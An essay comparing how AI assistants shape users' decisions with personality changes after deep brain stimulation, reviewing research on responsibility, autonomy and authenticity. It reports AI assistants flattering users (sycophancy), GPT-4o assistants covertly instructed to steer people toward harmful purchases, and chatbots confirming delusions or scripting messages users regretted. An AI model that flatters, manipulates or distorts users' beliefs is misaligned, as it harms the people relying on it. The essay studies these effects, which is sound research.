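# Responsibility and authenticity when AI assistants shape human decisions

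## Why compare AI advice with brain stimulation and involuntary acts?

An AI assistant is a conversational AI system that supplies information, recommends a course of action, drafts text or carries out tasks for its user. People consult assistants about money, health, relationships and work, and some send messages an assistant wrote. Steering is influence by an assistant that changes what a person decides, whether or not anyone intended the change. It raises the question of when a decision stops being a person's own, and the separate question of when somebody else becomes responsible for it. Both questions had already come up in medicine and criminal law. Since the early 2000s, doctors and philosophers have argued over patients whose conduct changed after surgeons put electrodes in their brains. For much longer, criminal courts have had to judge people who said their bodies moved without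 their control or that someone else induced them to act.

The clinicians Paresh Doshi and Pranshu Bhargava described one such patient, an elderly man who developed an aggressive hypersexuality as a side effect of deep brain stimulation (DBS), in which implanted electrodes send electrical pulses to a chosen brain area. According to Pugh (2020) in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, the man returned to his normal self once he had satisfied the urges, and admitted that he could not control them.

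Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student, disowned something much milder, a dating profile that an AI model had written for him. He had set up OpenClaw, a tool that lets an AI model send emails, buy things and run other errands online, and had told it to join several platforms. It went on to write his profile on a dating site and screen potential partners. Luo told Agence France-Presse that he was looking for love, but that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically" (Taipei Times, 2026).

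Both men were saying, more or less, "that was not me", but they meant different things. The patient regretted what he did with his own body, and he complains that he could not hold back. Luo did hardly anything, and he rejects the portrait, which he never asked for.

### How deep brain stimulation works

A surgeon places electrodes in the target area of the brain and a stimulator in the chest. The stimulator regulates the low current that the electrodes emit. *Losing Meaning*, a philosophical paper on neural interventions, describes a remote control that switches the device on and off and changes its settings. Why the current helps is not yet established, but the leading hypothesis, according to the research protocol *AI-DBS study*, is that it modulates pathological activity in neurons.

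The target of deep brain stimulation (DBS) depends on the illness. For Parkinson's disease, surgeons usually choose the subthalamic nucleus or the inner part of the globus pallidus, two small structures deep in the brain that help regulate movement. For essential tremor they choose a part of the thalamus, and for dystonia, a disorder of muscle tone and posture, the globus pallidus. Regulators have also approved DBS for obsessive–compulsive disorder and for epilepsy where other treatments have failed. Its use in depression and Alzheimer's disease remains experimental. In *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues (2026) judge that the early antidepressant results still need testing in placebo-controlled trials.

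Psychiatric uses of brain stimulation change the ethical problem. A new desire or mood is a side effect when doctors treat a Parkinson's patient's tremor, but doctors treating depression intend to change the patient's mood, and would consider the operation a failure if the patient's feelings and wants stayed the same. So a device changing what someone wants is not enough to show that something has gone wrong.

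Conventional DBS delivers the same stimulation whatever the patient's state. Clinicians program the settings and leave them largely unchanged between appointments, though patients can adjust the strength within a limit, according to *The Place of Local Field Potentials in Deep Brain Stimulation Programming*. A closed-loop device, which many authors call adaptive, measures brain activity and adjusts its own stimulation. In Parkinson's disease, it usually tracks the beta rhythm, an oscillation of 13 to 30 cycles per second in the subthalamic nucleus that correlates with difficulty moving. An algorithm changes the strength of the pulses as the rhythm rises and falls.

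Experience with closed-loop devices is still limited. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, eight patients spent two weeks at home on each kind of stimulation and reported their symptoms throughout. As a group, they had better overall well-being on the adaptive setting. Only three improved significantly as individuals, but six chose to stay on it. The patients knew which setting they were on, so hope may account for some of the improvement.

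Closed-loop devices are relevant to the comparison with AI because they change their output from moment to moment without anyone choosing each change. A patient on constant stimulation who begins to behave oddly can at least ask what the clinician altered, and when. *Using brain-computer interfaces*, a review of social research on such implants, summarises interviews and a focus group in which researchers asked 15 people with constant deep brain stimulation about a closed-loop version. Some welcomed the idea and expected to express themselves better. Others feared it would distort their sense of self. Another worry was that other people would hold the device responsible for what its wearer did.

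Like a closed-loop device, an AI assistant takes in a signal from the person and fits its output to it. Unlike someone receiving brain stimulation, the assistant's user reads the output and can reject it, but some implants also only inform. *Embodiment and Estrangement* studied patients in a first trial of an "intelligent" implant, including a woman whose device gave her forecasts and left the decisions to her. She said that it had been like an alien at first and that in the end "it became me". She is one patient, and another in the same trial had an experience at the opposite extreme, but her account is a reason to doubt that a device must act directly on the will to become part of a person's sense of who she is.

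### Four concepts that come apart

Agency is the capacity to act for reasons and to control what one does. Autonomy is governing one's choices by one's own values and judgement. Authenticity is the fit between a choice or trait and the person's self or values, though theories of the self disagree about what that fit is. Moral responsibility is being a proper target of praise or blame for an act.

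Writers on DBS have often conflated these four concepts. Françoise Baylis, for instance, defines agency as the ability to make informed and rational choices. Pugh notes that this is very close to a standard definition of autonomy in medical ethics, which requires a person to act intentionally, with substantial understanding, and free of controlling influences such as manipulation. Conflating the concepts is harmful because a patient or a user can lose one of the four and keep the others.

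A person can have agency without autonomy. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined an unwilling addict, who takes a drug while wishing he had no desire for it. He may act purposefully in finding a dealer, paying and hiding the evidence, but he rejects the desire that moves him. Pugh compares the hypersexual patient to this addict. A more everyday example is a robbery victim who hands over her wallet. She acts on purpose and for a very good reason, but against what she values.

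A person can also act freely on values that are not her own. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, discusses an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which someone brainwashes a good person into wanting to do something bad. Nobody compels her to do it, and she acts on beliefs and desires that favour it. But her action is not authentic, because the values came from the brainwasher, and most people would hesitate to blame her.

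A person can act authentically even when she fails to govern herself. Richter gives the example of someone who accepts that there are good arguments against eating meat but eats it anyway. Her choice goes against her own judgement, but it is still hers, because the inconsistency is part of who she is.

Blame also doesn't depend on whether an act is in character. Suppose a patient and considerate manager, sober and in no hurry, writes a humiliating message to a junior colleague, rereads it and sends it. She is to blame even if her friends are right that it was unlike her, because she knew what she was doing and could have stopped.

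Writers disagree about whether agency or autonomy comes first. Schönau and colleagues, who mapped agency for studying people with neural devices, treat agency as more basic, because a device can damage the capacity to act before the question of whether the acts are autonomous arises. Richter reverses the order, arguing that a movement counts as an action only if the person can relate to it as her own doing. Otherwise it is mere behaviour, like iron rusting in water. Richter therefore divides autonomy into operational, strategic and moral levels, and holds that the brainwashed woman still acts autonomously on the first two, asking, "Who else would act?" Much of this seems to be a disagreement over labels, since those two levels cover much of what other writers call agency. The narrower use of "autonomy" is more convenient here because it lets us say that the woman acted and leave open whether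 the act was hers in any deeper sense.

### The control and knowledge conditions

Responsibility for an act usually requires control and knowledge. These two conditions go back to Aristotle, who held that people act involuntarily when force moves them or when they do not know what they are doing.

To meet the control condition, a person must have guided the act through her own powers of choice and restraint. Someone who has a seizure and knocks over a child, or who is shoved into a child by a stranger, does not meet it. Philosophers disagree about how much control is enough, and in particular whether the person must have been able to do otherwise.

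To meet the knowledge condition, a person must have known what she was doing and roughly what would follow, or at least have been in a position to find out. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the vial is not to blame for the injury. A nurse who injects it because she never looked at the label is equally ignorant, but she is to blame because she caused her own ignorance. The same applies to control, so a driver who drinks until he cannot steer is not excused by a loss of control that he caused.

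These conditions for responsibility overlap with the tests for autonomy in medical ethics. Understanding roughly corresponds to knowledge, while intention and freedom from controlling influence roughly correspond to control. But the conditions and the tests are not the same. A nurse who carelessly gives the wrong drug did not intend to give it, so she did not autonomously choose to, but she is still responsible for giving it.

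Responsibility also requires that the person others blame is the one who acted. A patient who says that DBS made him "a different person" is almost always literally the same person as before. On Derek Parfit's theory, the best-known psychological theory of identity, a person at one time is the same as a person at another only if enough memories, intentions, beliefs and desires link them from day to day. The threshold is half the number of links that hold over a day in nearly everyone's life, and Pugh thinks DBS is highly unlikely to reduce them below that level. DBS may change identity in the looser sense of what someone is like, but that change does not by itself remove responsibility.

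The hypersexual patient has a plausible excuse under the control condition, though its strength depends on whether he could not resist his urges or only found it very hard. The brainwashed woman is a more troubling case because she knows what she is doing and controls her conduct well, so she seems to meet both the knowledge and control conditions. If she is still not to blame, then how people acquired their values must affect whether they are to blame. In that case, steering by an AI assistant could matter morally even when the user is calm, informed and free to say no.

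### Four forms of help from an AI assistant

How much control and knowledge users keep depends largely on what the assistant does. In the simplest case, it only supplies information. An Australian firm, Inland Fireworks, asked ChatGPT how to apply for a review after a state safety regulator seized $80,000 worth of its fireworks. ChatGPT gave a wrong email address, and the application, which the firm sent a day before the deadline, never arrived. Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the commissioner refused to give the firm more time and said the episode demonstrated the risk of relying on a chatbot without checking. He was ruling on a deadline, not on moral blame, but we blame the careless nurse for the same reason. The firm controlled what it sent and could have looked up the address.

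When an AI assistant recommends something, it supplies a conclusion as well as the information and reasons for reaching one. ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026) describes a confession box that the artist Olivia Tai set up in several American cities to collect people's secrets about AI. One confession was about having AI suggest a spot for a first date. The user still decides whether to go, but she may never consider the places the assistant left out, and she may adopt its reasons without weighing any of her own.

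Drafting affects expression more than choice. Some of Tai's visitors had decided for themselves to end a relationship and let AI write the text. Another had used ChatGPT for every message to a boyfriend, which makes it hard to separate the wording from the relationship. The consumer researcher Danielle Hass found that people given imagined scenarios of this kind felt guilty about using AI for personal messages because it seemed dishonest, whether or not they had used AI before. This suggests that people still see themselves as the senders of a message even when they doubt that its words are theirs.

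A New Zealand judge made a similar distinction when sentencing Michae Ngaire Win for arson, burglary, common assault and resisting police. Win had submitted letters of apology. Judge Tom Gilbert asked two AI tools to write such a letter and saw that the results resembled hers, and Win confirmed that she had used AI, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Christchurch District Court judge flags arsonist’s AI-generated apology*. He said he did not criticise her for using AI. But he reduced her sentence by only 5% for remorse, while her lawyer had asked for 10%, ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI* reports. A letter that anyone can generate with a one-line prompt is poor evidence of what its sender feels, but it doesn't show that she felt nothing. A person who writes badly may have used AI because she cared how the apology read.

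An assistant takes over the most when it acts for its user. Luo gave a broad instruction, but he did not control the profile the tool created from it, and he learned of the profile only afterwards. He had told an experimental agent to join other platforms because he wanted to explore what it could do, so it is fair to ask whether he should have foreseen something like this.

### Three questions

Schönau and colleagues sum up the confusion of people with neural devices in two questions: "Did I really do that? Is this me?" The person asking can easily confuse the two, and if someone else is harmed, there is also the question of who is responsible.

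In criminal law, a defendant who pleads automatism claims that he did not act, because his body moved without his conscious control. A user who reads advice and follows it has clearly acted. It is less clear whether the user of an agent such as Luo's has acted, since all Luo did was give the instruction.

The dispute over deep brain stimulation (DBS) is most useful for deciding whether an act was the person's own, because patients, families and philosophers have had to say what distinguishes restoring a person's self from displacing it. AI assistants raise the same issue in a weaker form, over many small choices, when they recommend options and draft text.

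The user is often responsible for an act that a brain stimulator or an AI assistant influenced, as Inland Fireworks found. But the clinicians who program the stimulator and the companies that build and sell the assistant may also be responsible, and blaming one party need not reduce the blame another deserves.

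## How far do AI assistants move people's decisions?

An AI assistant has steered a decision only if the user would have decided differently without it, or with different advice from it. Researchers can't observe this in a single person, who decides only once, so they randomly assign people to different kinds of advice and compare what the groups do. The measured effect depends heavily on what they compare, which explains some of the apparent disagreement between studies.

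### Two opposed pension recommendations

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, measured how much people's choices differ when the advice they receive differs. They recruited 400 employees in South Korea, aged 35 to 55, who choose the investments in their workplace pensions and bear the risk. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, using a table of past returns, volatility and risk grades. Participants then saw a portfolio recommended by an AI system next to their own and could revise their choice. A computer simulated how each final portfolio would grow until the participant turned 60, and the result determined a real bonus of 500 to 30,000 won (up to about $20).

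Half of the participants saw an aggressive recommendation, which put 50% of the money into two volatile products with high past returns. The other half saw a conservative one, which put 10% into those two products and 40% into the two safest. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo generated the aggressive portfolio and its GPT-4o generated the conservative one, both from the same table. These were leading models when the experiment ran in spring 2024, but much stronger ones have since replaced them. The researchers gave each model the same request 100 times and used its most common answer, which came up 32 times with GPT-4 Turbo and 16 times with GPT-4o. A user who asked once could therefore easily have received a different recommendation.

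To compare portfolios, the researchers treated each one as a list of eleven percentages and placed it on a line between the two recommendations. If C is the conservative recommendation, A the aggressive one and p any portfolio, the position of p is

a(p) = ((A − C) · (p − C)) / ((A − C) · (A − C))

The dot means multiplying the two lists' entries for each product and adding up the results. The formula gives the conservative recommendation a position of 0, the aggressive one 1, and an even blend of the two 0.5. A portfolio can also fall outside this range. For example, someone who put everything into the safest product would score about −0.44. Pass-through is the gap between the two groups' average final positions, adjusted for where participants started. It would be 1 if everybody copied the advice and 0 if everybody ignored it.

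About 37% of the difference between the recommendations reached people's final pension portfolios (estimate 0.368, 95% confidence interval 0.303 to 0.433). The two recommendations differed by 40 percentage points in the share allocated to high-risk products, and the two groups ended up 13.7 points apart. Expected return rose with the risk, but the return per unit of risk did not detectably change.

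The 37% figure is an average, so it does not show the AI's share of each decision. It could arise if everyone moved about a third of the way towards the advice, or if about a third of people copied it outright. The individual data look more like the first case. After seeing the advice, 81% of participants revised their portfolios. Of these, 95% moved towards the recommendation, and on average they made about half of the suggested change. They also made changes that the advice had not called for.

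The 81% figure needs some care, because some people would have changed their choices anyway and no group had a second chance to choose without seeing advice. Pass-through avoids this problem because both groups had the same second chance. Choi and colleagues also found that people moved towards the particular portfolio they had seen, and that their changes had no measurable relation to the recommendation the other group received.

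Half of the participants in each group also read a short explanation of the recommended portfolio. Pass-through was 0.41 with the explanation and 0.32 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. This gives little support to the idea that people follow advice because its reasons persuade them. The quality of reasons may matter more than their presence, because users can supply their own reasons when the assistant gives none, but a bad reason counts against the advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice from AI if it came with a bad justification.

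Resistance to the recommendation was not always a sign of good judgement. About 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio beat the recommendation on both return and risk, but only 3% had one that did. Those who were wrong about this moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for the others. The researchers asked about these beliefs after the decision, so some participants may have been justifying their choice.

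### A conversation about a donation

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found no detectable effect when the decision was about giving money away. They entered participants in a lottery for a real £97 prize and asked how much of it they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won, promising to carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, some participants discussed the choice in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some did so with another participant, and some had no discussion. After exclusions, the sample was 572 people, including those who acted as advisers.

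Average donations were £25.8 after a conversation with ChatGPT, £28.3 after one with a person and £30.4 without advice, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The evidence that AI advice had no effect is also weak. The researchers calculated that the results were only about 2.4 times as likely if ChatGPT made no difference as if it made one, so a drop of several pounds remains possible.

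People's opinions of their advisers differed much more than their donations did. Participants rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy than the human advisers by almost one standard deviation, and found it more rational and convincing. Trust is therefore a poor guide to influence, at least for a decision like this one. Only 64% of those who talked to a person believed they had, but the donation result was the same when the researchers looked only at people who believed it.

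Differences in design help reconcile the two experiments. Choi and colleagues gave people opposite advice, whereas Maier and colleagues varied the adviser, and both kinds of adviser gave similar recommendations. When they named a sum, ChatGPT suggested £36.7 on average and the human advisers £35.9. Even if every participant had followed the advice exactly, donations in the two groups would have been almost equal.

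The comparison with no advice is a bit harder to explain. On average, ChatGPT suggested giving about £6 more than people gave without advice. If participants had moved 37% of the way toward the suggestion, as in the pension experiment, donations would have risen by a little over £2. The rise across the whole group would have been smaller, because ChatGPT named a sum in only 64% of conversations. An experiment of this size could easily miss such a small change. But people gave less after talking to ChatGPT than without advice, so the 37% figure can't be applied unchanged to this experiment.

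A more important reason may be that ChatGPT adapted its advice to the user. When the researchers put the donation decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation it suggested donating far less, and it affirmed the user's plans in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. Advice that endorses what each person already had in mind will not move the average much, and participants' initial figures did predict their final ones very closely.

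The type of decision probably matters too. Few people have a firm view on how to split a pension among eleven funds, while most have some idea of how generous they want to be. No experiment described here directly varied the type of decision, so this is a guess.

### Agreement and hidden aims

An assistant that mostly agrees with people can still influence them by making them surer of something they would otherwise have reconsidered. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of being accurate. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven AI models for sycophancy on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had ruled against the writer in every post, but the models took the writer's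 side in 51% of them on average.

Maier and colleagues fairly object that Reddit users are a harsh standard for comparison because they like to argue. But their own comparison of ChatGPT with ordinary participants still showed a wide gap.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either backed them or sided with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant. Those who had the sycophantic chat felt 25% more "in the right", about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, a difference of about half a point. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined disputes, where the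 feeling of being right was 62% and 43% higher and willingness to make amends was 28% and 21% lower. People may be harder to sway about their own conflicts because they know more about them.

The experiments had no control group that went without a conversation, so we cannot tell from them whether ordinary AI use makes people more or less willing to apologise than no conversation would. They also measured only people's intention to apologise, without checking who did. But the sycophantic assistant was realistic in that it endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products did.

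Telling participants that a reply came from AI rather than from a person did not detectably change its effect. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in an earlier preprint with the same title, offer a possible explanation for how the replies influenced people. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to consider that person's point of view. If that explanation is right, users were still weighing reasons but were missing some important ones. They rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality.

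*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) differs from those experiments in testing what happens when an assistant has a hidden aim. The 233 participants faced hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, for example a product with a low initial price but high subscription fees. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again.

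All the assistants ran on GPT-4o and had a profile of the participant's personality. The neutral assistant was told to serve the user. One manipulative assistant was secretly told to promote one of the harmful options, and another had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics. In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant. With the neutral assistant, the rate was 35.8% according to the paper's abstract and 28.3% according to its results section, but the gap is large either way. In the emotional decisions, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative assistants and 12.8% with the neutral one.

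The list of tactics added little. A one-sided instruction seems to be enough for a company to steer its customers, without any expertise in psychology. In the financial decisions, 87% of users described the assistant with a hidden aim but no list of tactics as helpful. Only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, although the researchers never asked about one.

These are the largest effects in any of the experiments described here, partly because of the set-up. The products had no brand names, participants risked nothing, and they had little to go on beyond a few lines of description and the assistant's comments. A real buyer could read reviews or ask a friend. The same kind of influence can also help people. With the neutral assistant, participants switched to the best financial option in 31.7% of cases, compared with about 5% with the manipulative ones.

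### Acting on advice after the conversation

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK residents talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the assistant's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

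Even in the control group, where people chatted about hobbies, GPT-4o made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and most people said they followed some of them. So the 75% who said they followed AI advice may include people whose behaviour it didn't change. Someone who exercises more after being advised to may have been planning to anyway. People's reports of their own behaviour may also be inaccurate, or shaped by what they think researchers want to hear. People were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which hints that some of it did change their plans, but this is only a correlation.

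People were no less likely to follow the advice when more was at stake, which the researchers found striking. Even among participants with the most severe problems, 62% reported following it. This is less alarming if the advice was good, and a filter in the experiment blocked the few messages that looked harmful. People's readiness to follow advice would matter more with an assistant like the ones Sabour and colleagues built.

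Giving the model personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The increase is small, but the model had only some demographic details and survey answers. A commercial assistant that stores months of conversations has far more information about its user. People who discussed a personal problem were no better off at the follow-up than those who had chatted about hobbies.

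### Distortion in 1.5 million conversations

All of these studies set people a task. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead looked at what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

On one definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her view of reality by convincing her that the forest is worthless scrubland. It might leave her facts alone but distort her value judgement by pressuring her into thinking that economic needs outweigh nature.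 Her action would be distorted if she still valued the forest but, being short of time, submitted a public comment drafted by AI that misstated her position. She would not have lost any ability, because she could still have written the comment herself.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. They compare this potential to a patient's dependence on a doctor who controls both the treatment and the patient's understanding of the illness. That dependence makes harm possible, even if a good doctor does not cause any. The researchers counted a distortion as actual only when the conversation showed signs of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

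| Kind of distortion | Example of severe potential | Share of conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms a delusional belief or supplies invented information | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer. The rates varied widely by subject. When the researchers included moderate cases, they found some potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about healthcare or society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which makes up around 40% of all use. The overall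 average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone asking whether to leave her husband. Even a rate of 0.018% would mean 18,000 conversations a day at a volume of 100 million, which Sharma and colleagues assume for illustration.

Reality distortion began more often with the assistant emphatically confirming a suspicion the user had voiced than with the assistant making something up, which was rare. The user then built on the confirmation, sometimes into an elaborate story of persecution. When seeking value judgements, users typically asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong and accepted the assistant's answer. When users wanted help with actions, the assistant often wrote complete scripts. In some conversations it supplied romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying.

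A summary of about 50 cases describes users who sent such messages to partners, former partners or relatives, then regretted it and felt that "it wasn't me". They felt this even though, unlike Jack Luo with his dating profile, they had the text in front of them and chose to send it, so by the ordinary tests of control and knowledge they did it themselves.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval dropped well below average when there were signs that a value judgement or an action had gone wrong, but stayed above average when a user had adopted a false belief. It makes sense that users who regret sending a text message would give lower ratings than users who have come to believe in a conspiracy, because the second group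 doesn't realize that anything went wrong.

AI companies use such ratings in training, so they could end up rewarding the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested this with one of the scoring models that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people prefer. On 360 prompts designed to invite distortion, choosing the highest-scoring answers did not change the rate of problematic answers much, although users' ratings might suggest that it would rise.

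The figures for actual distortion are probably too low. The researchers could examine only one conversation at a time, and most people who regret following advice have no reason to go back and tell the assistant. Others never realise they were affected. This may be why the main sample contained no actual distortion of values, since a person whose values have shifted judges the shift by her new values. An initial filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations that should have counted as at least moderate.

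The figures for potential distortion could be too high or too low. Claude models labelled the 1.5 million conversations, which were private and too numerous for people to read. In a test against human labels, over 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of the human's. But the scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so a difference of one level can decide whether a conversation counts as moderate. Some labels were clearly wrong. For example, the category for users who treated the AI as their master included conversations in which the user made the AI play the servant.

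A user who asks for a script and sends it unchanged may be surrendering her judgement, or she may know exactly what she wants to say and be glad of the help. Even a perfect labeller could not always tell which from the transcript. The transcript also doesn't show what she would have done without the assistant, which one would need to know to say that it steered her. The regretful phrases are not exact quotations either, because the software that summarised the conversations wrote illustrative wording instead to protect privacy.

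### Whether AI-assisted work feels like one's own

The people who regretted their messages are a tiny minority, but a milder form of the feeling seems common. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, asked 201 American adults to recall one creative work they had made alone and another they had made with AI, most often writing or visual art. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how authentic they had felt while making each one, with items such as whether they had felt they were wearing a "false face". The average was 6.14 for work done alone and 4.95 for work done with AI. In a second study, with 250 British adults, the averages were 6.21 and 4.97.

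The drop is large, but even the lower scores are above the middle of the scale. Most people apparently felt the AI-assisted work was less theirs, but not that it was somebody else's. They also reported more guilt and shame, though at low levels.

It is hard to say how much of this the AI caused, because participants chose which works to make with AI. In the second study, the sense that a work contained less of the maker's love statistically accounted for about 55% of the gap in authenticity. Carson and colleagues think that using AI makes people feel they have put less love into a work, which in turn makes it feel less authentic. But people may also choose to use AI for works they already care less about. An experiment that assigned everyone to write the same letter, with or without AI, would help separate the two explanations.

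Feeling inauthentic is different from having been steered. The participants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment mostly found their assistant helpful while it was leading them towards bad purchases. Someone who lets AI polish her wedding speech, on the other hand, may feel like a fraud even though the speech expresses exactly what she meant.

Skill may also affect how much people mind AI's involvement. Carson and colleagues cite a study by He in which experts lost more of their sense of ownership and agency than novices did when they used AI for creative work. They suggest that AI displaces the skills and judgements that experts have built their identities on.

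## Does deep brain stimulation change who patients are?

Most of the experiments with AI advice used random assignment, which is rare in research on how DBS affects the self. Most of what researchers know comes from interviews, and some of the best-known claims rest on one patient or a few dozen.

### The early reports

Much of the worry began with patients whose operations had worked. Schüpbach, Gargiulo and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, assessed 29 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery on the subthalamic nucleus and again 18 to 24 months after it. The patients moved much better, their thinking had not measurably declined and their quality of life had improved, but their social adjustment had not improved. Seventeen of 24 couples had marital conflicts, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had jobs before the operation went back to work. Some patients also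 had trouble with how they saw themselves and their bodies.

Later work is consistent with this. *Tackling psychosocial maladjustment in Parkinson's disease patients following subthalamic deep-brain stimulation* reports that social or family adjustment gets worse in about a third of patients. *Subthalamic Stimulation Improves Short-Term Satisfaction with Life and Treatment in Parkinson's Disease* reports no gain in satisfaction with social relations or with life as a whole. But a marriage can suffer without anyone's personality changing. Clinicians use the term "burden of normality" for the difficulty of suddenly becoming well after years of organising a life around an illness.

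*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes "Mr. B.", who had lived with obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) for 46 years. In 2006 surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Within six months, with the help of behavioural therapy, his symptoms went from extremely severe to mild. Around that time he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and it moved him deeply. For years afterwards he played almost nothing but Johnny Cash, although he had preferred the Rolling Stones for decades. He called himself "Mr. B. II", a new and improved version of himself.

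Whenever the patient's stimulators ran down, he went back to his old records without noticing. Because his taste changed as the stimulation stopped and resumed, his case is stronger evidence of causation than most. It doesn't show that the stimulation affected his musical taste directly, though. He had also become far less anxious, and Mantione and colleagues consider whether Cash's songs simply suited a more confident man.

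### What patients said

For *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 OCD patients between 6 and 91 months after their operations. Thirteen felt they had become more themselves, four felt unchanged and one felt less herself. A woman the researchers call Lea said her compulsions used to hide her, and that "it is actually Lea who is at the foreground now".

The question "did you change as a person?" was ambiguous. Some patients answered "totally" and others "not at all", but both meant that they were now who they really were without OCD. A yes-or-no questionnaire would have recorded these answers as opposites.

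At first, the woman who felt less herself had sexual desire so strong that it seemed to belong to someone standing next to her. That feeling went away when her doctors changed the settings, but she still had a short temper. A therapist who had known her since she was 15 agreed that she had not been short-tempered before. Another patient, "Janet", had become blunter and less interested in other people, and lost friends over it. She disliked the change, but she thought that this was who she was and that OCD had made her too accommodating.

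Mr. B. took part in these interviews too, under the name "Adrian". He believed he had become the man he would have been if he had not developed OCD at 13, and he recognised some of his father's habits in himself. His wife was glad he suffered less but felt that "this is not the man I married". He talked to strangers in shops and didn't notice when he annoyed people. When his doctors tried other settings, the compulsions came back at once.

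We can't conclude from these interviews that about 70% of OCD patients become more themselves. De Haan and colleagues chose participants for their variety, and therapists sometimes recommended people who had unusual experiences or expressed themselves well. The treatment also included behavioural therapy, and many patients were still taking medication.

Results were more mixed among Parkinson's patients. In *I Miss Being Me*, Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues (2017) interviewed 17 Australians one to six years after surgery, and eight described some estrangement from themselves, often in episodes. The worst affected was a woman who developed mania and attempted suicide. She felt she had been observing somebody else, and her children said they didn't recognise her. She hated the implant and wished she could pull it out.

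More of the patients felt estranged from themselves even as they improved. One woman felt 15 years younger after her operation, tried to move a pool table and ruptured a disc in her back. One man said that DBS had made him almost the person he used to be, but he also had fits of uncontrollable emotion in which he seemed to have lost his true self.

Gilbert and colleagues concluded that patients who had felt more alienated by their illness were more likely to feel estranged after surgery. None of the four patients who had not seen Parkinson's as an intrusion reported estrangement, while eight of the other 13 did. But four is a small group, and all 17 patients were relying on memory. Someone who felt miserable at the interview may have remembered both the illness and the operation more negatively.

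### Had theory outrun the data?

Frederic Gilbert, who led those interviews, also led the best-known criticism of this literature. In 2018 he and two colleagues argued that philosophers had inflated a "bubble". Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2020) repeat the criticism in *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble*. They argue that theoretical papers suggesting that DBS alters personality, identity, agency, autonomy, authenticity or the self had multiplied, with few primary studies to support them. They add that such papers can do harm, and that if patients refuse a useful operation because of unfounded claims, the researchers who made those claims bear much of the responsibility.

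The way the 2006 findings were later used lends the charge some support. *Neurosurgery in Parkinson's disease* (Agid, Schüpbach and colleagues, 2006), a companion report, described the same kind of trouble at home and at work. It explained that the trouble came "not directly from a modification of the patients’ personality" but from the difficulty of fitting back into family and working life, as quoted in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). Ethicists have nevertheless cited findings of this kind as evidence of changed personalities.

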